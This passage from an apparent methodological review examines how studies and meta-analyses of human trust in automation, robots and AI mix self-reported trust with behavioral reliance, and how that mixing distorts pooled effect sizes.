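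In many settings the decision also matters most. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiographer who uses an aid to diagnose a tumor. The diagnosis leads to the treatment, whatever the radiographer thinks of the aid. The paper also cites an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Trust ratings and behavior differed so much that Schmitt and colleagues called the result a "trust reliance paradox".

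This is a good argument for measuring behavior, but it does not show that behavior measures trust. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiographers will follow an aid should watch what they do. If they ignore it, the hospital will also want to know why, and a count of rejected recommendations can't show whether they distrusted the aid, were confident in their own judgment, or lacked time.

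Even when people have something to lose, their actions may not reflect what they expect to happen. A National Academies report describes research by the psychologist David Dunning on a game in which one player can give $5 to a second player, who may then return $10 or keep everything. Players estimated, on average, that about 45% of people would return the money. A 45% chance of $10 is worth $4.50, so on that estimate alone they should have kept their $5, yet most gave it away. They may have felt a social obligation that would be weaker or absent with a machine.

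Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend combining behavioral measures with self-reports. Other researchers measure a trust intention instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision aids for industrial tasks, measures this intention as "intended reliance". Measuring intention avoids treating behavior as trust, but time pressure or a lack of training can still prevent people from doing what they intended.

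### A general rating and a specific act

Part of the gap arises because researchers often ask people once, after the task, how much they trust the system, then compare that general opinion with the choices those people made at particular moments during the task.

*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes attitudes and behaviors by their target, action, context and time. In the earlier research it reviews, attitudes were strongly related to behavior only when at least the target and the action matched. The table applies this principle of correspondence to the operator with the pressure alarm.

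| Element | "I can trust the system" | What the researcher records | A question that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the alarm system as a whole | the high-pressure alarm on tank 4 | the high-pressure alarm on tank 4 |
| Action | none stated | going to the tank | going to the tank |
| Context | none stated | a night shift with another problem to fix | a busy night shift |
| Time | none stated | tonight | tonight |

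The operator could sincerely agree that she can trust the system and still stay at her desk tonight, because the checklist item does not cover night shifts or competing problems.

A more consistent questionnaire would not close the gap between self-reports and behavior. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study by Corey that used an established, reliable attitude scale and still found a correlation of only 0.02 with behavior. They also cite Fishbein and Ajzen's example of researchers using people's general attitude to religion to predict a specific act, attending church.

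Researchers can get a stronger correlation by making the question more specific. Srinivasan and Thomason found a close match between trust and switching using ratings given just before each decision. But if the question also names the action, as in the last column of the table, the operator is predicting what she will do. The correlation is then stronger because the researcher has measured a trust intention instead of attitudinal trust.

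Researchers can instead make the behavioral measure more general, for example by recording an operator's responses to many alarms over several weeks and how often she checks the gauges. Temporary influences such as a busy night would then partly average out, but lasting influences would remain, so an operator with great confidence in her own skill might still use the automation less than her trust suggests.

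### How much measurement error explains

Random measurement error weakens correlations (attenuation). Yu corrected for error in the ratings but assumed there was none in the behavior. Suppose instead that trust ratings have a measurement reliability of 0.9 and a count of followed recommendations has a measurement reliability of 0.5. The square root of 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.67, so even a perfect true correlation would be measured as 0.67. Correcting for this much error raises Patton's average correlation from 0.15 to 0.22 (0.15 / 0.67), which is still weak.

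By the same calculation, measurement error alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.15 only if the reliability of the behavioral measure were as low as 0.1. Nine tenths of the variance in people's counts would then be noise.

A value around 0.5 is plausible for a short experiment. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, define measurement reliability as

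variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose operators act on 60% of alarms on average, and their underlying tendencies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 100. If each operator receives 20 alarms, chance adds an error variance of about 115, so the measurement reliability is 100 / 215 = 0.47. With 80 alarms each, reliability rises to 0.78. Researchers who want to know whether trusting people rely more should therefore record many decisions from each person.

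Some experimental designs make this problem worse. Dang and colleagues describe a "reliability paradox" in which tasks often produce clear differences between conditions because people respond alike, which leaves few stable differences between people to correlate with other measures. In the example, suppose the operators' tendencies had a standard deviation of only 5 points. A better alarm that raised the response rate by 10 points would then have a larger standardized effect (a d of about 0.8 instead of 0.7), making the experiment better for comparing alarms. But the measurement reliability of the 20-alarm count would fall from 0.47 to 0.17, making the experiment worse for comparing operators.

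Self-reports and behavior are often weakly correlated outside research on machines too. Dang and colleagues report average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between self-reports and behavioral tasks for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They do not attribute the weak correlations entirely to measurement error, because some of the tasks have good reliability and correcting for error doesn't always strengthen the correlation.

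Their other explanation is that the two kinds of measure involve different processes. Laboratory tasks are highly structured and encourage people to do their best, while questionnaires usually concern everyday behavior. In one study, traits such as narcissism were related to how people rated their own empathy but not to how they performed on reliable empathy tests, which suggests that people with these traits are able to empathize but not inclined to.

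The comparison with trust is imperfect because a self-control questionnaire and a self-control task are supposed to measure the same thing, whereas attitudinal trust and behavioral reliance are different by definition. A weak correlation between the two self-control measures is therefore a problem for at least one of them, but a weak correlation between trust and reliance is a problem only for researchers who use one in place of the other.

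### Differences between people and changes within a person

Many designers want to know whether a person who comes to trust a machine more will then rely on it more. A correlation across people doesn't tell them, because the pattern within each person can be the opposite of the pattern across people. Three invented operators work first with a weaker aid and then with a better one:

| Operator | Trust, weaker aid | Reliance, weaker aid | Trust, better aid | Reliance, better aid |
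|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 70% | 5 | 90% |
| Ben | 4 | 60% | 6 | 80% |
| Cleo | 5 | 50% | 7 | 70% |

Each operator's trust rating is 2 points higher with the better aid than with the other, and their reliance is 20 percentage points higher. But with either aid, Cleo, the operator who trusts it most, relies on it least. Perhaps she gives generous ratings but is also the most skilled operator and often does the work herself.

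A researcher could calculate three different correlations from these data:

| What the researcher compares | r |
|---|---|
| The three operators, with one aid at a time | −1 |
| All six pairs of trust and reliance, ignoring who they came from | 0.20 |
| Each operator's ratings and reliance as distances from her or his own average | 1 |

The 0.20 correlation comes from mixing the other two patterns and doesn't describe either. It is close to the averages in the literature. A correlation of that size is compatible with a strong link within each person but isn't evidence for one.

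The perfect correlation within each person doesn't prove that trust changed behavior, either. To test this, a researcher would have to change trust while keeping the aid the same, for instance by telling some operators about the aid's good record elsewhere. Even then, the information could change their behavior for reasons other than trust.

Studies that follow individuals over time can find much stronger links between trust and reliance than studies that compare people. In Lee's pasteurization plant, a model based on changes in trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's personal bias, explained 61% to 87% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This result can't be attributed to trust alone, because the model included two other influences and time-series models of this type typically also use past behavior to predict present behavior. A follow-up experiment linked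 the personal biases to operators' general attitudes toward automation, which suggests that people with the same trust and self-confidence can differ in how readily they use a machine.

Dang and colleagues describe a study of snacking that shows the same difference between comparing one person at different times and comparing different people. The study repeatedly tested people's self-control with a task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Changes in a person's performance predicted how much that person snacked in the next hour, but people who generally did better on the task did not snack less.

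## What the main meta-analyses counted as trust

Self-reported trust and behavioral reliance are only weakly related, so readers of a meta-analysis need to know whether it combined them. That depends on how the team defined trust and which outcomes it included. A team that combined them could still test the type of measure as a moderator. The oldest of the main meta-analyses pooled only self-reports, and two recent ones also included behavior. The abstracts of two others do not give the outcome types.

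### Robots in 2011: only self-reports

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) set out to measure how features of the person, the robot and the environment affect "perceived trust". They included studies only if trust was "a directly measured outcome" of an experimental manipulation. The phrase "perceived trust" suggests self-reports, but the inclusion rule could also cover behavior, since some researchers might consider how often operators follow a robot's advice a direct measure of trust, though others might call it indirect.

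The team also published a longer version for the US Army, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), which adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. It lists "compliance with the robot" as a possible antecedent of trust rather than a measure of it, but none of the pooled effects concerns compliance.

The Army version has tables of all 116 effects with the measure behind each one, so readers can check how the team applied the rule:

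| Measure of trust | Correlations | Group comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire without a name | 55 | 46 |
| Self-report scale with a name, or adapted from one | 14 | 1 |
| Behavior | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 47 |

The tables do not give the number of questions, so readers cannot tell how many of the 101 effects in the first row came from a single rating. These effects may not all concern attitudes, either. Hancock and colleagues say the studies asked people whether they *would* trust a robot in certain risky situations, which is close to a trust intention.

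Some of the original studies probably recorded behavior too. Ross's 2008 dissertation, which supplied 38 of the 116 effects, has "Trust and Reliance" in its title, and the titles of two other papers mention accepting or adhering to a robot's recommendations. The tables list only self-reports for all three. If these studies also measured behavior, Hancock and colleagues left those results out, which would fit their interest in perceived trust.

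The team seems to have been less strict about its rule that studies had to be about a robot. The largest correlation (0.86) comes from a paper on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation.

The overall results were r = 0.26 for the correlations (95% interval 0.21 to 0.31) and d = 0.71 for the group comparisons (0.53 to 0.89). Both are averages over very different antecedents of trust. Correlations with trust averaged 0.34 for the robot's performance, which includes its reliability, but only 0.03 for attributes such as its personality or human likeness. In the group comparisons, the averages were 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes, although the performance average comes from only two studies.

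For some antecedents, the sign of the effect is arbitrary. In one study, Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did (d = 1.70). In another, Chinese participants trusted a robot less than American participants did (d = 0.29). The tables list both as positive effects of culture. The overall d of 0.71 therefore doesn't measure how much trust a designer could expect to gain by improving a robot.

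Sampling error accounted for only about 5% of the variance among the correlations and 36% of the variance among the group comparisons. The team pooled no behavioral measures, so the rest must have come from sources other than mixing self-reports with behavior, such as differences between the questionnaires, the robots or the antecedents. Heterogeneity alone therefore does not show that a meta-analysis of trust mixed the two kinds of measure.

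For the same reason, Hancock and colleagues could not have tested whether self-reports and behavior gave different results. They wrote that research on trust in robots relied almost entirely on subjective responses, typically collected once after an interaction. They warned that what people say about trusting a robot doesn't always match what they do, and recommended adding trust games and physiological measures.

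### Automation and AI: outcomes missing from the abstracts

Schaefer and colleagues extended this work from robots to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. The average effect over all antecedents was g = 0.48 for group comparisons (Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples) and r = 0.34 for correlations. Antecedents related to the automation averaged g = 0.53 and r = 0.41, while those related to the person averaged g = 0.49 and r = 0.16.

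Schaefer and colleagues call these results "moderator effects", but the moderator is the kind of antecedent, not the kind of trust measure. In the abstract, they do not define trust or say which outcomes they included.

The abstract of *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which Kaplan and colleagues published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, leaves the same questions open. The team took data from 65 articles and divided the antecedents of trust into those related to the person, the AI system and the context. All three groups predicted trust. They also examined four uses of AI as possible moderators: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles, and algorithms with no body. The abstract does not mention the type of trust measure as a moderator. Yu writes that earlier reviews largely overlooked theoretical and methodological moderators, and cites this one as the example.

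These abstracts do not show that either team mixed self-reports with behavior. Hancock and colleagues did not list their outcomes in the 2011 abstract either, but their tables contain only self-reports. The same caution applies to *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2020), an update of the robot meta-analysis by Hancock and four colleagues.

### Vulnerability in 2024: self-reports and behavior in one average

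In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) combined self-reported and behavioral measures. They wanted to know whether the way a person is vulnerable to a robot changes how much experimenters can raise trust. They quote Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of it as a willingness to be vulnerable. They do not choose between the two and suggest that neither may fully suit robots.

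The team searched for studies from January 2011 to June 2020 and screened 5,309 records, but only 21 studies met its requirements and reported enough data. Studies had to measure trust as an outcome, either through behavior or with a questionnaire of more than one item. A study that asked people for a single rating of their trust in a robot would therefore not have qualified, but one that recorded whether people let a robot into a dormitory did. Single ratings are usually criticized for random error, but that criticism applies equally to single decisions.

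McKenna and colleagues list the source of the outcome for each of their 36 effects:

| Source of the outcome | Studies | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 9 | 15 |
| Behavior only | 3 | 5 |
| Questionnaire and behavior | 9 | 16 |

The 16 effects in the last row are hard to separate by measure because each is a single number with both labels, and the table does not show whether it came from the questionnaire, the behavior or an average of the two. One study of an economic game has two entries for the same comparison and sample size, with effects of 2.35 and 0.03. The entries may come from different measures or from different parts of the study, but their labels are identical.

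The behavioral measures also vary. Five of the 21 studies used economic games, and some of these measured how much money participants entrusted to a robot. Vereschak and colleagues advise against this measure.

The average over all 36 effects was g = 0.36 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.59), with an I² of 70%. McKenna and colleagues then removed four extreme effects, which reduced the average to 0.33 and I² to 32%. Partly because the studies used different outcome measures, they chose a random-effects model, which allows for differences between studies but does not explain them.

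The only moderator they tested was the kind of vulnerability:

- relying on a robot of unknown competence
- giving it personal information
- risking money in a game
- working close to a large, heavy robot

The average effect was largest for the first kind, at 0.49, but the four kinds did not differ significantly (p = 0.53).

The team could have run a similar test on the type of measure, at least for the 20 effects based on only one type. Four of the five effects based only on behavior are negative, compared with three of the 15 based only on questionnaires. This is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't establish a difference, because the five behavioral effects come from three studies that varied different things, such as a robot's gaze or whether it was delivering food.

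### AI in 2025: four types of trust

Yu's meta-analysis in the 2025 thesis is the only one of the five that clearly tested whether results differed by type of trust measure. Yu adopts the definition by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, but also includes other kinds of measure. Articles qualified if they were in English, had appeared by April 2023, studied individual people's trust in AI as a cause or an outcome, and reported enough data to calculate a correlation. Sixty-seven articles failed the last requirement. The final set contained 592 effects from 120 studies in 104 articles.

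Yu and a coauthor sorted the trust measures into four types:

| Type | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement that one is confident in the system, or that it is truthful |
| Attitude | A rating of how much one trusts the AI, or how comfortable one feels relying on it |
| Intention | Whether one would follow its recommendation or plans to use it |
| Behavior | How often people follow its suggestions, how much they monitor it, what personal information they disclose, how much money they invest in it |

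They also recorded whether each measure was subjective or objective. Yu's "behavior" is broader than behavioral reliance. The thesis mentions head movements and brain activity as other ways to measure it, although neither involves using or following a system.

The line between belief and attitude is hard to draw. Yu cites the Jian checklist as an example of measuring trust as a belief, and the item "I am confident in the system" fits that description. But another item, "I can trust the system", is closer to Yu's examples of attitude. The checklist also includes an item on the system's integrity, which Yu treats separately as a judgment of trustworthiness that comes before trust. Researchers who average the items into one score therefore combine beliefs, attitudes and judgments of trustworthiness.

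Yu acknowledges that some scales combine several types of trust. For example, a scale may ask whether an artificial agent seems reliable, which is a belief, and whether the respondent could trust it if they worked together, which is an intention. The study then reports a single score for both. Yu calls for finer classification in future work.

To check the coding, both coders independently worked through 30% of the articles. Their average agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

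kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement in 40% of cases, a kappa of 0.88 means the coders agreed in about 93%. They then discussed their disagreements and divided the remaining articles, so only one person coded each of those.

This is good agreement, but Yu reports only an average, with no separate figure for the type of trust measure. The coders also recorded simpler facts, such as whether a study took place online. They could have agreed on nearly all of those and less often on whether a scale measured belief or attitude. High agreement also does not solve the problem of mixed scales, because two coders can consistently label a scale "attitude" even when half of its items concern intentions.

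Most of the evidence does not match Yu's definition of trust as willingness. The performance of the AI system was the antecedent with the most studies, 68. Of these, 42 measured trust as an attitude, 13 as behavior and 8 as an intention, the type closest to willingness. The other 5 do not appear in the comparison by type of measure, which has no row for belief. Yu found no statistically significant moderation by type of measure for any antecedent, although some averages differed noticeably.

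### The rules side by side

| Meta-analysis | Definition of trust | Outcomes admitted | Type of measure recorded? | Type tested as a moderator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, 2011 | Attitude | "Directly measured" trust; all 116 effects are self-reports | Yes | No, as there was no behavior to compare |
| Schaefer and colleagues, automation, 2016 | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not mentioned in abstract |
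| Kaplan and colleagues, AI, 2023 | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not mentioned in abstract |
| McKenna and colleagues, robots, 2024 | Attitude and willingness, without a choice between them | Questionnaires with several items, and behavior | Yes, but 16 of 36 effects have both labels | No |
| Yu, AI, 2025 | Willingness to be vulnerable | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior | Yes, as four types | Yes |

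These differences make it risky to compare the overall averages. The 0.71 from 2011 and the 0.36 from 2024 both describe "trust" in robots, but the first is an average of self-reports and the second includes behavior. The two meta-analyses also covered different antecedents and applied different rules about single ratings. The lower 2024 average therefore does not show that robots became less able to win people's trust, or that later experiments were less effective.

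### Keeping the measures apart

Some recent reviews sort studies by type of measure without pooling them. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) covers research on whether robots and virtual characters lose people's trust when they look almost human and therefore eerie. Forty-six of the studies used only self-reports, and 14 of these combined a trust survey with stated intentions. Only seven studies included observed behavior, such as following advice or making decisions in a game, and these also used surveys. A meta-analysis of this literature would mostly pool self-reports, even if its inclusion rules allowed behavioral measures.

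In a 2026 review that includes an exploratory meta-analysis of measures for competent use of generative AI, Verí recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependency separate. The dependency questionnaire Verí describes, tested on 1,333 people in six studies, covers problems such as constantly thinking about the AI tool. Patton's "dependence" is a different concept and refers to acts of using or following a system. A meta-analyst who searched for both words and pooled the results would combine a possible harm to the user with ordinary use of a machine.

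Self-reported behavior, as in the questionnaire by Hou and colleagues, is also easy to misclassify. Meta-analysts would group it with the Jian checklist if they coded only whether a measure was subjective or objective, and with counts of followed recommendations if they coded only whether it concerned attitudes or actions. They need to code both features to separate it from the checklist and the counts.

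## What mixing the measures does to a pooled effect

Combining questionnaire and behavioral results in a meta-analysis can make the pooled effect misleading. The size of the distortion depends on how far apart the two kinds of result are and how much of each went into the average. Readers can often estimate the distortion from published figures.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a better pressure alarm raises operators' trust ratings by 0.6 standard deviations but raises the rate at which they act on alarms by only 0.2. If p is the share of the total weight that goes to questionnaire studies, a meta-analysis of all the studies will find

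pooled effect = p × questionnaire average + (1 − p) × behavioral average

The pooled effect is 0.52 when questionnaires have 80% of the weight and 0.28 when they have 20%. A reader comparing two meta-analyses with these results might conclude that alarms had come to inspire less trust, although the only change was that researchers recorded behavior more often.

A measure's influence on the pooled effect depends on its share of the total weight, not its share of the studies. If the analyst weights by sample size, a few big online surveys can outweigh many small laboratory experiments. A random-effects model gives studies more equal weights when their results vary widely. Two analysts can get different pooled effects from the same studies partly because their models mix the measures in different proportions.

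Mixing also adds to heterogeneity:

variance of true effects = average variance within each type + p × (1 − p) × (difference between the two averages)²

In the alarm example, suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each type and both types have equal weight. The variance within types is then 0.01, and mixing adds 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, so 80% of the total variance comes from mixing. A random-effects model would estimate an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Only 6% of the true effects would lie between 0.35 and 0.45, because 0.4 is in the gap between the two clusters. If the effects followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, 18% would lie in that range.

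The factor p × (1 − p) is largest for an even mix and much smaller for a very uneven one. If behavioral studies had 5% of the weight, mixing would add less than 0.008 to the variance, even though the behavioral average is a third of the ratings average. Modest heterogeneity therefore doesn't show that behavior agreed with the ratings, because there may have been too few behavioral studies to raise it much.

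### Taking Yu's averages apart

Yu gives separate attitude and behavior averages for five antecedents of trust in AI, which is enough to apply both formulas. Numbers of studies are in parentheses.

| Antecedent | Attitude | Behavior | All measures pooled | Share of variance due to the attitude–behavior difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the AI system | 0.28 (42) | 0.14 (13) | 0.24 | 7% |
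| Age | −0.06 (14) | 0.13 (6) | −0.01 | 58% |
| Gender (positive = women trust more) | 0.09 (9) | −0.03 (7) | 0.04 | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 (6) | −0.12 (7) | −0.05 | 53% |
| Whether an AI or a human does the task | 0.07 (14) | 0.47 (10) | 0.28 | 48% |

For performance, the attitude studies had 15,182 participants and the behavioral studies had 6,412, so p, the attitude studies' share of participants, is 0.70. The formula gives 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.14² = 0.0041. Yu's standard deviation of true correlations for performance is 0.25, which is a variance of 0.0625, and 0.0041 is 7% of that variance.

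Mixing the measures does little harm in this case. Better performance goes with more trust on both kinds of measure, and the pooled 0.24 isn't far from either average. Most of the heterogeneity is among the attitude studies. Their true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.30, so if they follow a bell curve, the middle 80% run from about −0.10 to 0.66. For the behavioral studies, the middle 80% run from 0.04 to 0.24. Leaving out the behavioral studies would therefore make the remaining results more varied.

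The pooled result for age is much more misleading. The separate averages suggest that older people rate their trust in AI slightly lower but act in a slightly more trusting way, while the pooled correlation of −0.01 suggests that age has nothing to do with trust. An employer who read only the pooled figure would miss that older staff might follow an AI system more than their survey answers imply.

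For the comparison of AI with humans, the pooled effect of 0.28 overstates the effect on ratings, which averages close to zero, and understates the effect on behavior. Yu's table does not state whether a positive value means more trust in the AI or in the human, so it shows the size of these effects but not their direction. The pooled effect also depends on how the studies are weighted. Behavioral studies make up 42% of the studies in the two groups but have 62% of the participants. If the separate averages stayed the same, weighting them by number of studies would give 0.24, and weighting them by number of participants would give 0.32.

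The percentages in the last column are rough. They leave out the few studies of intentions and rely on Yu's figures, which are rounded to two decimals. Using shares of studies instead of participants changes the percentages to 6% for performance, 76% for age and 50% for AI versus human. However they are calculated, mixing the measures matters little for performance and a lot for age and AI versus human.

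Differences in the mix of measures can also distort comparisons between meta-analyses. Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 for a robot's performance, based on five studies. Yu's 0.24 for AI could suggest that performance matters less for AI than for robots. But Yu's attitude studies alone give 0.28, which reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.06 and falls within the interval around the robot estimate (0.25 to 0.43).

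### Are these differences real?

These gaps may be due to chance. None of them was significant in Yu's meta-regressions, which test whether the averages differ.

This is odd because some of the gaps look too large to be due to chance. For AI versus human, the 95% interval is −0.02 to 0.16 for attitudes and 0.30 to 0.65 for behavior. By a rough calculation from these intervals, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors. One possible explanation is that Yu's averages weight studies by sample size, while the random-effects regression gives small studies relatively more weight. A few large behavioral studies with strong effects could then produce a wide gap in the table but not in the regression, and the gap would reflect those studies more than behavioral measures in general.

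Yu's table also shows only the antecedents whose averages differed noticeably, out of about 30 relationships in the meta-analysis. With that many relationships, some large gaps would appear by chance, and the largest are likely to be exaggerated.

Some of the groups are also small. The behavioral average for age comes from six studies with 993 people in total. Yu identified one study of age, with 720 participants, as an outlier, and removing it changes the pooled correlation from −0.01 to −0.05. That study must be in either the attitude group or the behavioral group, because the studies of age outside those two groups have fewer than 720 participants in total. If it is in the behavioral group, it supplies almost three quarters of the people there, and the finding that older people act more trustingly depends mostly on that study.

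### Measures and study designs

Researchers who measure behavior often run different kinds of studies from researchers who use questionnaires. Yu also compared correlational studies with experiments, and here the evidence for a difference is stronger:

| Antecedent | Correlational studies | Experiments | Significant in the meta-regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the AI system | 0.36 (38) | 0.15 (29) | No |
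| Transparency | 0.47 (5) | 0.25 (61) | No |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.42 (6) | 0.09 (5) | Yes |
| Experience with AI | 0.47 (5) | 0.09 (19) | Yes |
| Risk of the task | −0.03 (8) | 0.04 (9) | Yes |

For performance, the difference in study design could account for the whole gap between the attitude and behavior correlations. If all 13 behavioral studies were experiments, their expected correlation, based on the design averages alone, would be about 0.15. Of the other participants, 63% would then be in correlational studies and 37% in experiments, which gives an expected correlation of 0.63 × 0.36 + 0.37 × 0.15 = 0.28. Yu's actual figures are 0.14 for behavior and 0.28 for attitudes.

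This means that a reader can't attribute the gap to the type of measure. It doesn't prove that design is the cause, because Yu's tables show each moderator separately and some of the behavioral studies may have been correlational. An analyst could separate the effects of measure and design by entering both into the same meta-regression, if there were enough experiments measuring attitudes and correlational studies measuring behavior.

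Behavioral studies can also be unrealistic. In five of the seven studies with observed behavior in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, participants made decisions about hypothetical scenarios or static pictures of agents instead of interacting with an agent. A difference in results between the behavioral and questionnaire studies could therefore come from the scenarios or pictures rather than from how trust was measured.

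### Two ratings on one questionnaire

Correlational studies may find stronger effects because participants often rate both the antecedent and their trust. Someone who tends to give generous ratings will tend to rate both an AI system's performance and her trust in it highly, even if the two opinions are unrelated. Researchers call this common-method or shared-method bias.

In a simple model, a share m of the variance in each rating comes from the same general tendency, and the rest reflects the person's actual opinions. The correlation between the ratings is then

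observed r = (1 − m) × true r + m

If the true correlation is 0.15 and m is 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.36. A shared tendency of that size would be enough to explain the difference between Yu's experimental and correlational averages for performance.

Nobody has shown that m is that large in these studies, and there are other explanations. Experimenters change what the system actually does, and participants may not notice the change in a short session. Correlational studies typically ask how well people think the system performs, which should be more closely related to their trust than its actual performance is. Some of that relationship is also nearly circular, because judging a system competent is part of what people mean by trusting it.

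A mixed average is also affected by whether trust and its antecedent were measured with the same questionnaire. A general habit of giving high ratings inflates the correlation between self-reported trust and ratings of performance, but it has much less effect when trust is measured by counting followed recommendations. The gap between 0.28 and 0.14 might exist partly because the attitude figure is too high. To fix this, an analyst would have to pool the two trust measures separately and also separate studies that manipulated the antecedent from studies that asked participants about it.

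### Unequal corrections for measurement error

Yu's correction for measurement error set reliability at 1.00 for behavior, single-item ratings, and variables that researchers manipulated. The correction therefore increased the effects measured by questionnaire but not those measured by behavior.

Random error in the behavioral measures can explain only a small part of the gap for performance. If their true reliability were 0.6, the behavioral correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.18, still well below the 0.28 for attitudes. Closing the gap would require a reliability of 0.25. The same correction would widen the other gaps by raising the behavioral correlation from 0.13 to 0.17 for age and from 0.47 to 0.61 for AI versus human. Single-item ratings also contain random error, so the attitude averages should probably be somewhat higher too.

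Yu tested the effect of the missing reliabilities by repeating the analysis without filling any in. For performance, the average was 0.22 in the 55 studies that remained, compared with 0.24 in all 68. But leaving out studies changes what is being averaged, so this comparison can't show whether 1.00 was a reasonable value to fill in. For propensity to trust, the average was 0.12 in the ten studies that remained and 0.25 in all twelve. The two additional studies must have had correlations of around 0.5, so they probably explain more of the difference than any assumption about reliability does.

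### A check on the largest gap

Yu's gap between behavior and attitudes is widest for whether an AI or a human does the task. Other teams have pooled many experiments on that comparison, and if behavior really responded far more strongly than attitudes, their results should show it too.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effects from 327 experiments on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human employees. A negative correlation means that people responded less favorably to the machine. The team pooled the types of response separately:

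| Response | Effects | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals of the agent | 154 | −0.19 |
| Intentions toward the agent | 42 | −0.22 |
| Behavior toward the agent | 51 | −0.02 |
| Behavior toward the firm | 24 | −0.01 |
| Behavior concerning the customers themselves | 17 | −0.04 |
| All responses, including those not listed here | 943 | −0.13 |

Here the effect is smaller for behavior than for appraisals, the reverse of Yu's pattern. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be skeptical of machines but choose them or buy from them as they would with people. The overall average of −0.13 obscures the difference between behavior and appraisals because only 92 of the 943 effects concern behavior. If half the effects had concerned behavior and the separate averages had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about −0.09.

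The conclusion about behavior is a little too strong. The 95% interval for behavior toward the agent runs from about −0.12 to 0.07. That range includes −0.10, the team's threshold for a small effect, so a modest reluctance to rely on machines is still possible.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of consumers' resistance to AI, found a smaller difference between behavioral and other measures. Its results page, *Descriptive Statistics*, reports an average d of −0.14 for 67 behavioral effects and −0.23 for the other 373, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.29). The difference accounts for 0.4% of the variance in true effects, so mixing the measures barely matters in these data. Yu's gap between 0.07 and 0.47 is about 0.9 when converted to d, ten times the difference here.

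The result for behavior depends heavily on how behavior is defined. On the same page, the team also sorts effects into affective, cognitive and behavioral responses. This broader behavioral category, which presumably includes intentions, has 131 effects with an average of −0.22. An analyst who used it would find that behavior has about the same average effect as the other measures.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, another meta-analysis of people's preference for AI or humans, also coded whether each outcome was an attitude or a behavior. It found that appreciation of AI was more pronounced for attitudes, whereas in the customer studies behavior was more favorable to machines than attitudes were. There seems to be no fixed rule for converting an effect on attitudes into an effect on behavior, even for one antecedent. The 0.47 in Yu's table probably depends heavily on which tasks and machines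 those ten studies used.

### Pooling attitudes and behavior separately

The simplest remedy is to report a separate average for each type of outcome, as Gelbrich and colleagues did. This also fits Raees and Papangelis's advice to treat reliance as a separate behavioral construct. The analyst should test the difference between the averages directly, because one average can be statistically significant and the other not, even when they are nearly the same size.

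Pooling each type of measure separately requires enough studies of each type. Only two of Yu's studies measured the effect of AI versus human on intentions, and the 95% interval for their average correlation runs from −2.10 to 2.24. Correlations must lie between −1 and 1, so this interval includes every possible value.

### Measuring both outcomes in the same study

When a study records both trust ratings and behavior from the same people, the participants, task and machine are the same for both measures, which removes most of the confounding between measure and study design. A meta-analyst can calculate the difference between the two effects within each study and then average the differences across studies.

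The standard error of that difference depends on how strongly the two outcomes correlate across people. If both effects have a standard error of 0.20, then

standard error of the difference = 0.20 × √(2 × (1 − r))

This gives 0.28 for r = 0 and 0.25 for r = 0.2. Because trust and reliance correlate weakly, using the same people improves precision only slightly, and the main benefit is that the comparison is fair.

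Self-reported trust and behavioral reliance may concern different things. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted an AI system and whether they trusted its information to be correct. They also played an economic game in which they could entrust the AI with up to 100 points, worth real money. Because participants knew that the AI played to maximize its own points, they could reasonably believe everything it told them and still give it no points.

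### Models for several outcomes at once

A multivariate meta-analysis estimates the attitude average and the behavioral average together. It can use studies that measured only one of them. If machines with large effects on attitudes also tend to have large effects on behavior, the attitude results help estimate the behavioral average.

The model has to allow for the fact that two effects from the same people share some of their sampling error. For small effects, their covariance is roughly

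covariance = r × standard error of the attitude effect × standard error of the behavioral effect

Again, r is the correlation between trust and behavior across people within the study, and many papers don't report it. Analysts can try several plausible values, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and see whether the conclusions change. Treating the two effects as independent makes their average look too precise. If each effect has a standard error of 0.20, the average has a standard error of 0.14 when r is 0, but 0.17 when r is 0.5.

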